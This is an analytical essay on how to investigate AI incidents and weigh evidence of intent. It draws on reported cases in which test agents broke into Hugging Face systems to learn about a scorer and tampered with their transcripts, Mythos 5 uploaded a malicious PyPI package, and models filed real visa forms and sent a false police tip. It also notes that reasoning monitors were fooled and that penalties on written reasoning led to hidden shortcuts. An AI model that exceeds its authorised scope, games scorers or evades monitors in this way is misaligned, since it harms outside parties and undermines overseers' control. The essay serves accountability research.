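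The agents' tampering with their own transcripts is better evidence, but about a different rule, which limited the method they could use. According to METR, the agents were instructed to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering, because they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. These agents therefore knew that they were breaking the rule about method. The statements about scope are better evidence of whether they knew that they had no permission to enter another company's systems.

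### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR had AI analysts classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. Most agents had more than one reason. The analysts tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as trying to help their peers. About 60 per cent seemed mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent in solutions or transcripts, though METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

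One episode comes close to a natural version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. PHASEONE[big], the agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the servers that supplied ExploitGym's target programs. If they were, agents could swap in easier targets. It sent other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] then appeared to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if it had supported the attack to reach those servers, but not if it had wanted to harm Hugging Face.

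The findings also suggest that "to get a passing score" is too narrow for the intent proposition, because it sounds as if each agent was working for its own score. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. JAN183411 reasoned that earlier agents' logs might contain something useful and that it could "help broader ecosystem". For the first command on a Hugging Face server, a better proposition is that the agent acted to help itself or other agents pass.

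These conclusions come from a short, restricted investigation. METR could not query the research model, so it could not test any motive by changing the situation. It also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request the data it wanted.

The seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. All three bear on whether the model has a lasting disposition, so METR's report should not be cited as evidence of one. Most of the transcripts also came from a search for agents that had used the message board, which excluded the many agents that never found it.

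The analysis also had weaknesses. METR did not have time to check the motive classifications in detail. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript uncritically, and it worries that the resulting picture is too charitable. OpenAI let the report include only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, so many of the others are paraphrases. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it was aware of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

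### Replaying the incident with one thing changed

Investigators can test an explanation directly by replaying the incident without its supposed cause. To test whether planted instructions caused the attack, they would delete the suspicious web page and see whether the agent still attacked. To test whether the agent was obeying another agent, they would delete the assignment. To test whether it misunderstood its scope, they would add a clear statement of which systems were off limits.

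Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on its own incidents. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack to the Opus 4.7 transcript, the model went ahead much less often. This supports the explanation that Opus 4.7 had misunderstood its scope, although Anthropic still faults it for rarely questioning its assumption.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install software, while repeatedly writing that the internet it could see was simulated. If that belief explained the upload, weakening it should have made the attack less likely. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, adding signs that the site was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it took actions outside the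 exercise stayed at about 45 per cent.

The model gave up its original route to PyPI only when it was told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of runs. The simplest reading is that Mythos 5 would not attack a target it was certain was real, but was not deterred by a strong possibility of harming real people. It is therefore incomplete to say that the model thought it was in a simulation, and saying that it knew it was attacking a real system overstates its certainty.

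Replays also help to explain why a model persists. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent when three turns did. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on because it has already been carrying on. An investigator who sees an agent ignore a warning from several steps earlier should consider this explanation before concluding that the agent defied the warning.

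Anthropic's edits could not reproduce the original environment perfectly. Most of the replays also started partway through a transcript, so the model could see its own earlier misconduct and may have been continuing the pattern. A comparison between edited and unedited replays is safer to rely on than any single percentage, because both kinds of replay share these faults.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

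When Anthropic first disclosed three of its incidents in July 2026, it said that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because the model believed they were. A forum post that month, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that this took the model's stated belief at face value when the model might have been reasoning towards the conclusion it wanted. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the July claim and said it should not have been so definite about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

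In the most telling test, Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but usually explained it away during the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no sign that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

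Questioning the model afterwards did not settle the matter. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask about real-world harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent when told that its operators would not read the answer. Tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic says that these tools can produce made-up content, and that it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting such text.

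Training can also change what a model writes without making it behave better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. An investigator reading that model's transcripts would have seen fewer admissions and might have taken this for an improvement.

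A statement of awareness should therefore carry a very different weight from the absence of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent that knows a break-in is forbidden writes that it is forbidden 60 per cent of the time. An agent that thinks the break-in is permitted writes the same thing 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is confused or repeating another agent's words.

LR if the agent writes that the break-in is forbidden = 0.60 / 0.02 = 30

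LR if it writes nothing about permission = 0.40 / 0.98 ≈ 0.4

Suppose training has discouraged such statements, so that an agent that knows the break-in is forbidden says so in writing only 20 per cent of the time. The first LR falls to 0.20 / 0.02, or 10, which is still useful. The second rises to 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.8, so the absence of such a statement is almost worthless as evidence that the agent did not know.

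METR's quotations are more persuasive than they might seem, because an agent has little to gain by writing that it lacks permission when it thinks it has permission. Transcripts without such a statement are harder to interpret, particularly because OpenAI redacted some of the information about how it trained the research model. Outsiders can't tell whether that training discouraged agents from writing such statements.

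A model's statement that an action is permitted, or that nothing is real, needs the most caution because it may be an excuse. It can also mislead automated monitors. In tests, Anthropic found that monitors looking for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

### The visa applications

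In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a group of much smaller incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company did not name the site. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a US State Department official who said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that all 20 were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments had failed to load. The department processed none of them.

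The model was probably pursuing a goal, since filling in and submitting a form takes several steps. It is much less certain that the model knew the action was out of bounds. If the practice page doesn't load and the model then finds the real form, it might take the real form as a replacement. Or it might recognise the live government site and submit the form anyway because that is the only way to finish. Either would leave an incomplete application on the real website, so we can't tell from the application which one happened.

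Better evidence would be the model's reasoning just before it pressed "submit", any instruction about live websites, and the details it entered. Investigators could also replay the task with the practice page working, and then with the page broken and a clear notice that the other site was real. If the notice stopped the model, that would favour a misunderstanding rather than a deliberate act.

One misunderstanding could explain all 20 applications if the same fault sent the model to the same site each time, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The repetition shows that the behaviour was not a one-off, but it doesn't show that the model acted deliberately, because a model can have a lasting tendency to make a mistake.

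The White House task force that deals with AI companies called the incidents Anthropic reported "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" implies an intention to deceive, which needs evidence beyond showing that the model lacked permission. Anthropic called the behaviour unintended, but that describes what the company wanted, not what the model was doing.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports another incident from the same disclosure, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," which was false because the model had seen nobody. But a model that thinks it is practising on a form may invent a plausible answer for an empty box, just as it would invent a name. To show that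 the model meant to mislead the police, an investigator would need evidence that it expected them to read the tip.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got past blocks, discussed their lack of permission and made choices over several days. An investigator can compare each explanation with this evidence. Submitting a public form involves no break-in and may take only minutes, so it will often leave much less evidence about intent, even when the records are perfect.

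### Whether a model can have intent at all

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject this line of inquiry. They argue that a model's outputs reflect no independent intent, knowledge or agency, and result simply from human processes and decisions. OpenAI's managers set the goals and the safeguards. In their view, an investigation that starts with the model's behaviour risks helping the company defend itself, because it makes an ordinary failure of safeguards look like a strange event that nobody could have foreseen. They would start with the company's decisions, such as resuming the cybersecurity evaluations in July after agents had taken over its software repository.

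Their warning about the company's defence is fair, and an intent proposition does not excuse OpenAI. But the claim that outputs result from human decisions is compatible with the claim that an agent broke in to learn about the scorer. People chose the task, the training and the network settings, and the resulting system searched for ways to pass and changed its plans when one failed.

To say that an agent intends a result, in Ward and colleagues' sense, is to predict that it would stop if it could get the result some other way. This implies neither consciousness nor blame. They offer the definition partly to answer the worry that words such as "believes" and "intends" make machines sound human, and they accept that it covers a very broad range of systems. Even a thermostat might qualify, since it turns off the heating once the room is warm.

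This weak notion of intent is still useful because different explanations call for different fixes. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had clues that the attack was unauthorised, so a prompt that clearly lists the permitted systems should prevent many incidents like that one. The same prompt would be a poor safeguard for Mythos 5, which followed a reminder about scope for a turn or two and then often returned to its earlier behaviour.

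## Answering the questions in stages or together

METR could study why the agents attacked Hugging Face without first proving whose agents they were, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already matched their records. Other investigators will have less evidence. They may be fairly confident about which model acted, have one or two signs that it acted deliberately, and need to work out what they can conclude from both findings together.

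Staged evaluation settles one question, then answers the next as if the first answer were certain. Joint evaluation weighs all the evidence against explanations that each answer every question, such as "model M did it, and did it deliberately". Forensic scientists have faced versions of this choice since the 1960s, first with traces such as glass and paint and more recently with cloned voices. Applying their arguments to AI incidents extends that work.

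### Testing for a match, then asking how rare it is

Suppose police find flecks of paint on a crowbar and want to know whether they came from a broken door. In the two-stage method, which Parker set out formally between 1966 and 1968, the analyst first tests whether the two paints can be told apart. If they can, the analyst rules out the door and stops. If they can't, the analyst estimates how many other paints would also be indistinguishable from the flecks, because a match is stronger evidence when few others would match.

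Ausdemore, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Stage Approach for the Inference of the Source*, revived the two-stage method for data so complex that nobody can write down the probabilities a likelihood ratio (LR) needs. They used infrared measurements of paint from 166 cans, with about 7,000 values per measurement. Their test gives each pair of measurements a similarity score, then checks whether the scores involving the paint flecks look like the scores among samples from the known source. The analyst chooses how often the test may wrongly exclude the true source, such as 5 per cent of the time. Repeating the test on the other cans shows what share of them would also have matched.

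People often skip the second stage, estimating how rare the matching features are. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classified 1944 Bell Laboratories report on identifying enemy radio operators by their voices. The report proposed collecting data on how common each speech characteristic was, since a similarity that many speakers share is less informative. When Lawrence Kersta promoted "voiceprints" in 1962, he largely dropped this idea and relied on comparing pictures of speech by eye. According to Ausdemore and colleagues, analysts of glass, paint and fibres in most cases still judge a match from training and experience, without estimating its rarity.

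Ausdemore and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method has serious faults even when an analyst completes both stages. They prefer a likelihood ratio whenever the analyst can calculate one.

The best-known fault is a cliff at the threshold, where almost identical evidence leads to very different conclusions. If the analyst excludes the door whenever the test result is below 0.05, the door is ruled out completely at 0.049, but at 0.051 it remains a possible source and the analyst goes on to work out how incriminating the match is.

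The method also can't count a match in the suspect's favour. The value of a match depends on how many other sources would have matched, and at worst, all of them would have and the match is worthless. A likelihood ratio (LR), by contrast, can fall below 1, which supports another source without ruling out the suspected one.

Poor traces make this worse, because the less information the flecks contain, the harder it is to exclude any door. A degraded sample is therefore easier to link to whichever suspect the police have. In most sciences, failing to find a difference is the cautious result, but here it counts against the accused. The second stage reduces the problem, because a degraded sample will also match many other paints, but it can't reverse it.

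Finally, there is no coherent way to combine the result with other evidence. A model-fingerprinting service that reported only "match" or "no match" would have the same faults, however carefully it measured how often other models matched.

### Is the voice a clone, and whose voice is it?

Both of Parker's stages help to answer a single question, whether two samples share a source. With a suspected voice clone, the examiner has to consider both whether a human spoke at all and who the speaker was.

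Finnian Kelly and colleagues proposed giving a deepfake detector's output its own likelihood ratio in the *Book of Abstracts* (2025) from the conference of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics. This ratio is the probability of the detector's score if the recording is a deepfake, divided by its probability if the recording is real. The group, from a speech-technology company and two police forces, left open whether an examiner should run the detector first and compare speakers afterwards, or combine the two.

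One reason to run detection first is that there seems little point in comparing speakers if nobody spoke. But an examiner who then treats the recording as human has turned an uncertain result into an assumption. Detectors can look very reliable in tests, and another abstract in the IAFPA volume reports an error rate of 0.12 per cent on 1,000 recordings from a standard collection. Performance in a real case also depends on the recording device, background noise, compression, accent and the method used to generate the fake, which the examiner may not know.

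Yang and colleagues want examiners of voice evidence to weigh the possibility that the voice was artificially generated together with the usual explanations, that the same person spoke or that a different person did.

In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an examiner has a good method for one question but no separate method for the other. They recruited two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely did this kind of casework at the time. Both took a listening test, and one, Examiner A, also processed 20 Czech recordings with the usual casework tools.

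There were five recordings for each of four public figures: one genuine, two complete clones and two partial clones in which one of four sentences was synthetic. One clone of each type came from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and the other from a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs. Examiner A compared each recording with a separate genuine sample of the same person. The examiner knew that some recordings were synthetic and was told to consider this, but did not know which.

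| Recordings (four of each) | LR for same speaker against different speaker | Number flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| Complete clone, YourTTS | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 |
| Complete clone, ElevenLabs | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| Partial clone, YourTTS | Includes one of 215 | 4 |
| Partial clone, ElevenLabs | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

The two complete ElevenLabs clones that went undetected had LRs of 32.7 and 14.9, well within the range for genuine speech. The examiner missed the first even though its average pitch was about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the reference sample. The LR can also miss a partial clone because it covers the whole recording, so three genuine sentences can mask a synthetic one. The examiner caught the YourTTS recording with an LR of 215 only because something sounded odd between 13 and 17 seconds.

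More careful listening would not obviously solve the problem. In the Czech listening test, Examiner A correctly identified all 16 genuine sentences but only 4 of the 16 sentences in complete ElevenLabs clones. Examiner B correctly identified all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic.

The study is small, and only one examiner did the casework test, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Examiner A's warning about synthetic speech may have made the results better than they would be in ordinary casework. On the other hand, the cloning technology was already about two years old when the study appeared.

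An LR of 32.7 is not an error in itself, because it compares the suspect with another human speaker, and a good clone of the suspect does sound more like the suspect. As an invented example, suppose that before the comparison the speaker has a probability of 0.4 of being the suspect, 0.4 of being another person and 0.2 of being a clone of the suspect's voice. Suppose also that a good clone is just as likely as the suspect's real voice to give this result. After the comparison, the probabilities are about 0.65 for the suspect, 0.02 for another person and 0.33 for a clone. The comparison has nearly eliminated the other person, but the suspect is still only twice as probable as a clone.

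Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting the identity LR separately from any conclusion about whether the speech is synthetic, and calling the synthesis question inconclusive unless the laboratory has validated its detector under similar conditions. That is sensible while validated detectors are scarce, but their own results show that the two questions share evidence. All four complete YourTTS clones had identity LRs below 1, so the speaker comparison was also detecting signs of synthesis. Anyone who later combines the two reports therefore can't treat them as unrelated.

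### Combining the two tests in one score

Engineers who design voice checks for banks and call centres have worked on this combination for about a decade. Their field, spoofing-aware speaker verification, aims to accept a caller only if the voice is both human and the customer's. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs. In a cascade, which is the staged version, each test makes its own yes-or-no decision and the caller must pass both. An end-to-end system turns the speech directly into one score, but when it makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether it misjudged the speaker or missed a clone. A modular system keeps two separate tests and combines their scores.

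The logarithms of two LRs can be added when the LRs come from independent evidence on the same pair of propositions, such as a voice and a face used to judge whether a caller is the customer or someone else. Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification* that the scores from a speaker test and a clone test can't be added this way, because the speaker test compares the customer with another person, while the clone test compares real speech with synthetic speech.

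They give an example in which the probability is 0.30 that the caller is the customer, 0.65 that it is another person and 0.05 that it is a clone. If all mistakes are equally serious, the system should refuse the caller, who is probably not the customer. A rule based on adding the scores compares 0.30², or 0.09, with 0.65 × 0.05, or about 0.03, and accepts the caller because the low probability of a clone offsets the high probability of another person.

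Their better formula is:

score = −log[(1 − ρ) × e^(−a) + ρ × e^(−b)]

Here *a* is the logarithm of the LR for the customer against another person, *b* is the logarithm of the LR for the customer against a clone, and ρ (rho) is the share of clones among the callers whom the system ought to refuse. Without the logarithms, the formula becomes:

combined LR = 1 / [(1 − ρ) / LR against another person + ρ / LR against a clone]

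In the invented example above, the LR was 32.7 against another person and 1 against a clone, and clones made up a third of the alternatives, so the combined LR is about 2.8. If clones made up only 1 per cent, the combined LR would be about 25.

Wang and colleagues tested several methods on a standard set of recordings and compared their equal error rates. This is the error rate at the point where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses callers equally often. Adding raw scores gave 20.46 per cent. Converting the scores to properly scaled LRs before adding them reduced this to 2.73 per cent, and the formula achieved 1.43 per cent. A more refined version of addition reached 1.56 per cent, too small a difference from the formula to show which is better. But on a newer, harder set of recordings, Kurnaz and colleagues found that non-linear combinations consistently beat linear ones. They also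 trained the two tests towards a shared goal while keeping them separate, so engineers could still see which one had failed.

A bank needs only to accept or refuse a caller, and it can estimate ρ from past calls, but a court has no such record for an unusual case. Wang and colleagues note that forensic scientists prefer to keep LRs separate from prior probabilities, but show that the formula allows this only when ρ is 0 or 1.

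### Four explanations for one AI incident

The same issue arises when an investigator asks which model acted and whether it acted deliberately. Suppose someone or something using an account for model M has broken into a company's server. The investigator considers four explanations and has two findings. In a fingerprint test, the commands matched M's usual behaviour, and the logs contain a concealment step, in which the intruder gave a malicious file a harmless name. All the numbers are invented.

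| Explanation | Probability before the findings | Probability of a fingerprint match | Probability of the concealment step | Product of the three | Probability after both findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: M did it deliberately | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.054 | 0.56 |
| B: M did it, but not deliberately | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.19 |
| C: Another model did it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.19 |
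| D: A person did it using M's account | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The calculation assumes that these are the only explanations, and that under each of them the two findings are independent.

In a staged evaluation, the investigator begins with the fingerprint and asks whether M acted:

A and B together: (0.10 + 0.40) × 0.90 = 0.45

C: 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

D: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

Probability that M acted = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.82

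The investigator then takes M as certain and uses the concealment step to choose between A and B:

Probability that M acted deliberately = (0.10 × 0.60) / [(0.10 × 0.60) + (0.40 × 0.05)] = 0.75

Joint evaluation instead multiplies across each row of the table and divides each product by their total, 0.097. The probability that M did it deliberately is 0.054 / 0.097, or about 0.56. The staged figure of 0.75 is much higher because it assumes M was involved.

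Multiplying the two staged answers, 0.82 and 0.75, gives 0.61, which is still too high because 0.82 was calculated before considering the concealment step. That step also bears on who acted. Its probability is 0.16 if M acted (averaged over A and B) and 0.25 if M did not (averaged over C and D after taking account of the fingerprint). The step therefore has an LR of 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64, for M having acted, and reduces the probability from 0.82 to 0.74. Multiplying 0.74 by 0.75 gives the correct answer, 0.56.

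So a finding that makes it more likely that M acted deliberately, if M acted, also makes it less likely that M acted at all. An investigator who treated concealment only as evidence of intent would miss the second effect.

A threshold can do more damage than the arithmetic, as in Parker's cliff. If the investigator considers intent only once the source is at least 85 per cent certain, the inquiry stops at 82 per cent. The investigator never weighs the concealment step and reports that the source is unproven, even though deliberate action by M is more probable than the other three explanations combined. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the inquiry continues on the assumption that M acted, although all the evidence together makes that only 74 per cent probable.

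The order of the stages also matters if the investigator discards explanations along the way. An investigator who began with the concealment step would put the probability of a person using the account at 0.50 and of M at only 0.29, and might start looking for a human suspect. If the investigator kept all four explanations open, the fingerprint would then bring the probability of deliberate action by M to 0.56, the same result as before.

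### A DNA case where an early decision went wrong

In one example from forensic DNA analysis, the true answer was known. In 2013 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave laboratories DNA mixtures to interpret. One contained DNA from a woman and two brothers. In the accompanying story, one brother was her consensual partner and the other was suspected of assaulting her.

An analyst traditionally decides how many people contributed to a DNA mixture before comparing it with a suspect. *When Evaluating DNA Evidence within a Likelihood Ratio Framework* describes a mixture that could be mistaken for the DNA of two people. The likelihood ratio for the suspected brother is 0, which excludes him, if the analyst assumes two contributors, and about 2.1 million if the analyst assumes three. Eleven participants in an exercise using this mixture excluded him, although his DNA was in it.

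The alternative is to keep both possibilities open and weight them by how well each explains the mixture. The software used in the paper gave three contributors a weight of 0.96 and two a weight of 0.04:

(0.96 × 2.12 million) + (0.04 × 0) ≈ 2.04 million

The circumstances also help an analyst set the weights. The woman had had sex with her partner 12 hours before the alleged assault, so his DNA was likely to be present, and an attacker would be a third contributor. Information about what people did therefore affects how an analyst should assess whose DNA it is, even though activity comes above source in the hierarchy of propositions.

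### How to weight the alternatives

A court might want a single LR for "M did it deliberately" against everything else. Multiplying the probabilities of the two findings gives 0.54 for A, 0.045 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.035 for D. The LR for A is therefore 12 against B, 9 against C and 15.4 against D. To get one number for all three, the investigator has to average the alternatives, and the prior probabilities weight them in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2:

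LR = 0.54 / [(4/9 × 0.045) + (3/9 × 0.06) + (2/9 × 0.035)] ≈ 11.3

The prior odds for A are 1 to 9, so an LR of 11.3 gives posterior odds of about 1.26 to 1, which is the same 56 per cent.

Depending on the weights, the LR ranges from 9, if C is the only realistic alternative, to 15.4, if D is. Someone who doesn't want to choose the weights can report that range, and most readers would draw much the same conclusion from either end. In the voice-clone illustration, the range is 1 to 32.7, so the LR depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a clone is.

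*When Evaluating DNA Evidence within a Likelihood Ratio Framework* accepts that these weights blur the usual division of labour between scientist and court. It recommends that scientists assign and disclose the weights. It also points out that scientists already assign weights, usually without noticing, because leaving out an alternative gives it a weight of 0. The speaker comparison in the Czech study gave clones a weight of 0 by leaving them out. That scientists already assign weights seems a good answer to the objection that weighting is too subjective.

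### When stages give the right answer

Staged evaluation is exact when the first answer is certain, and close to exact when it is nearly certain. If the evidence of source in the M example were much stronger, with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a match under C or D, the joint probability of deliberate action by M would be 0.7498, compared with 0.75 in the staged evaluation. In the Hugging Face investigation, it was nearly certain whose agents were responsible. It was less certain which of OpenAI's models a particular agent was running, so an investigator assessing an individual agent would need to account for that uncertainty.

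Multiplying the staged answers is also exact if the later finding is equally probable whether or not M acted. If the concealment step had a probability of 0.16 under both C and D, the same as its average under A and B, the probability of M would stay at 0.82. The joint answer would be 0.61, the same as the product of the staged answers, 0.82 × 0.75.

The investigator could safely ignore the fingerprint when choosing between A and B because it was equally likely to match whether or not M acted deliberately. If M wrote differently when it knew it was breaking a rule, the fingerprint would also be evidence of intent, and the investigator would have to use it in both stages.

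An investigator can test for these conditions by asking whether a later finding would be as likely if the earlier answer were wrong. For example, a model's written statement that it lacks permission would be much less likely if a person had typed the commands by hand, so it is evidence about who acted as well as about intent.

### What each approach has going for it

Working in stages lets different specialists handle each part, which helps because comparing a model's outputs takes different skills from interpreting its reasoning, and few people will have both. It also makes mistakes easier to find. Ausdemore and colleagues point to research suggesting that juries and other lay people find the two-stage method easier to follow than a likelihood ratio. They also say that even scientists get confused when they have to use a likelihood ratio to update a prior belief.

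Joint evaluation also requires more assumptions. An investigator has to estimate how likely another model or a human intruder would be to take a concealment step, and that estimate may be little more than a guess. The number of estimates also grows quickly with the number of findings. If there are ten yes-or-no findings that might all affect one another, each explanation needs 1,023 separate probabilities.

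Bias is another concern, because an analyst who knows that the intruder covered its tracks may be more willing to call a borderline fingerprint a match. Keeping the transcripts from the fingerprint analyst prevents this. It also stops that finding from influencing the result twice, once openly and once through the analyst's judgement.

The argument for joint evaluation is that real findings often bear on more than one question. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a man stamps on a woman's head. The blood on a suspect's shoe matches hers, with an LR of 1,000, and a mark on her face matches the sole, with an LR of 50. If two specialists report only on where the blood and the mark came from, multiplying their results gives 50,000. But this leaves out the pattern of the blood, which would be likely on a shoe used for stamping and rare on other shoes, with an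 LR of 375. A scientist who considers whether someone wore this shoe during the stamping can include all three findings and, if they are independent, reach an LR of about 18.8 million.

The scientist would have to recalculate that number if the suspect changed his story. If he said that he had accidentally kicked her once while running for a taxi, her blood on his shoe would no longer be surprising. Two specialists who had each answered a narrow question about source might not realise that their results had lost most of their value.

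These arguments are mostly compatible. An investigation can divide the work among specialists, to use separate expertise, keep clear records and protect against bias, and still combine their results in one calculation that accounts for shared evidence and uncertainty. For this to work, each specialist has to report how probable their finding is under every explanation. In the M example, the fingerprint analyst would supply 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05, and the log analyst would supply 0.60, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70. Neither needs to know what the other found. If the log analyst reported only that "assuming M acted, it probably acted deliberately", the investigation could not use that in the joint calculation.

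### Bayesian networks

Forensic scientists use Bayesian networks to combine results in this way. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box, or node, represents something uncertain, and arrows show which nodes directly affect the probabilities of others. Each node has a table of probabilities. When someone enters a finding, software updates the probabilities in the rest of the network. The University of Dundee's *Combining evidence* recommends diagrams of this kind for moving from questions about source to questions about activity, because they show how the findings depend on one another.

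The network for the M example would have one node for the four explanations, with arrows to a node for the fingerprint and a node for the concealment step. Having no arrow between those two nodes means assuming that the two findings are independent under each explanation. With ten yes-or-no findings, assuming independence also reduces the number of probabilities needed per explanation from 1,023 to ten.

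The fingerprint might not be independent of concealment, because a model that deliberately hides its tracks might also disguise its style. Suppose the fingerprint matches only 60 per cent of the time in such cases, instead of 90. The investigator would add an arrow from concealment to the fingerprint, and the probability that M acted deliberately would fall from 0.56 to 0.46. The two analysts can still work separately, but somebody has to notice the connection and ask the fingerprint analyst for the extra figure.

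*A template for constructing Bayesian networks in forensic biology cases* (Taylor, Biedermann and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure for building a network in a working laboratory, where one person may examine an item and another may evaluate the results. The scientist starts with the competing propositions, adds the activities each side describes, groups similar findings and then adds those findings to the network. The scientist then adds nodes for how material could have moved and stayed in place, and for any background conditions. Finally, the scientist checks that no entry in the network accidentally makes a proposition impossible.

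In their example, a woman says her brother bit her over her underwear while she was staying at his house. He agrees that she stayed there but denies biting her. The laboratory finds signs of saliva and a small amount of male DNA that matches the brother's Y chromosome. Fathers pass this chromosome to their sons, so the DNA would also match her father, with whom she normally lives. The network therefore includes living with the father as an activity, even though neither side disputes it. Taylor and colleagues accept that they could have left out such undisputed activities and adjusted the probabilities elsewhere, but they found the fuller diagram easier to explain.

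A network also lets investigators see which guesses matter most. In the M example, the 0.05 chance that M would take a concealment step without acting deliberately is hard to estimate. Raising it to 0.15 reduces the probability of deliberate action from 0.56 to 0.41. Raising the chance that the fingerprint matches a human intruder from 0.05 to 0.15 reduces that probability only to 0.49. Investigators would therefore do better to run M on permitted tasks and count how often it gives files misleading names than to spend the same time refining the fingerprint.

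Bayesian networks do not show the order of events, and they are awkward when one version of the story has steps that another lacks (Robertson, Wilson and Smith, 2024, *Chain event graphs for assessing activity-level propositions in forensic science*). AI incidents often raise both problems. A chain event graph instead begins as a tree in which each path is a complete story, and then merges branches that continue in the same way.

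Robertson and colleagues apply it to a case adapted from a real one, in which police found £107,000 in used banknotes in a man's safes. About half the notes carried traces of heroin, compared with 2 to 5 per cent of notes in general circulation. Two of their four stories are almost identical. In both, drug dealers used the notes to buy jewellery from the man, but he knew where the money came from in the prosecution's version and not in the defence's.

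The heroin on the notes doesn't help us choose between those two stories, because the notes would be equally contaminated in either. His decision to keep the cash in safes might help, since a jeweller who thought the money was legitimate would be more likely to take it to the bank. Similarly, if an AI investigator is choosing between A and B, further evidence that the commands came from M would strengthen both explanations equally. The investigator needs to find something that M would have done differently if it had thought it had permission.

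## Moving from what the model did to who is responsible

Suppose an investigator concludes that model M broke into the server and did so deliberately. M cannot pay damages or go to prison, so someone still has to decide which person or organisation is responsible for the harm. Forensic scientists leave the equivalent decision, at the offence level, to the court. It makes sense for investigators of AI incidents to do the same, because "reasonable" and "reckless" are legal terms whose meanings vary by country, and how careful a company ought to have been is a value judgement.

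The investigator can still supply most of the facts that the decision depends on.

| Question | Records that may answer it | How a court or regulator can use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task? | The prompt, the task files and the approval for the run | To work out what people wanted the model to do |
| Who chose its permissions and safeguards? | Configuration files and risk assessments | To judge whether the precautions were reasonable |
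| Who saw warnings? | Alerts, incident tickets and staff messages | To establish what people knew or should have known |
| Who could have stopped the run? | Access rights and on-call rules | To identify who had control |

Most of these records concern people, so the agents' transcripts contain few of the answers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR's report on the Hugging Face breach did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company investigated itself.

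### Causing harm, being at fault and being liable

Roughly speaking, a company causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without something the company did or failed to do. It is at fault if it fell short of a standard, for example by taking less care than a reasonable company would. It is liable if the law makes it pay compensation or punishes it.

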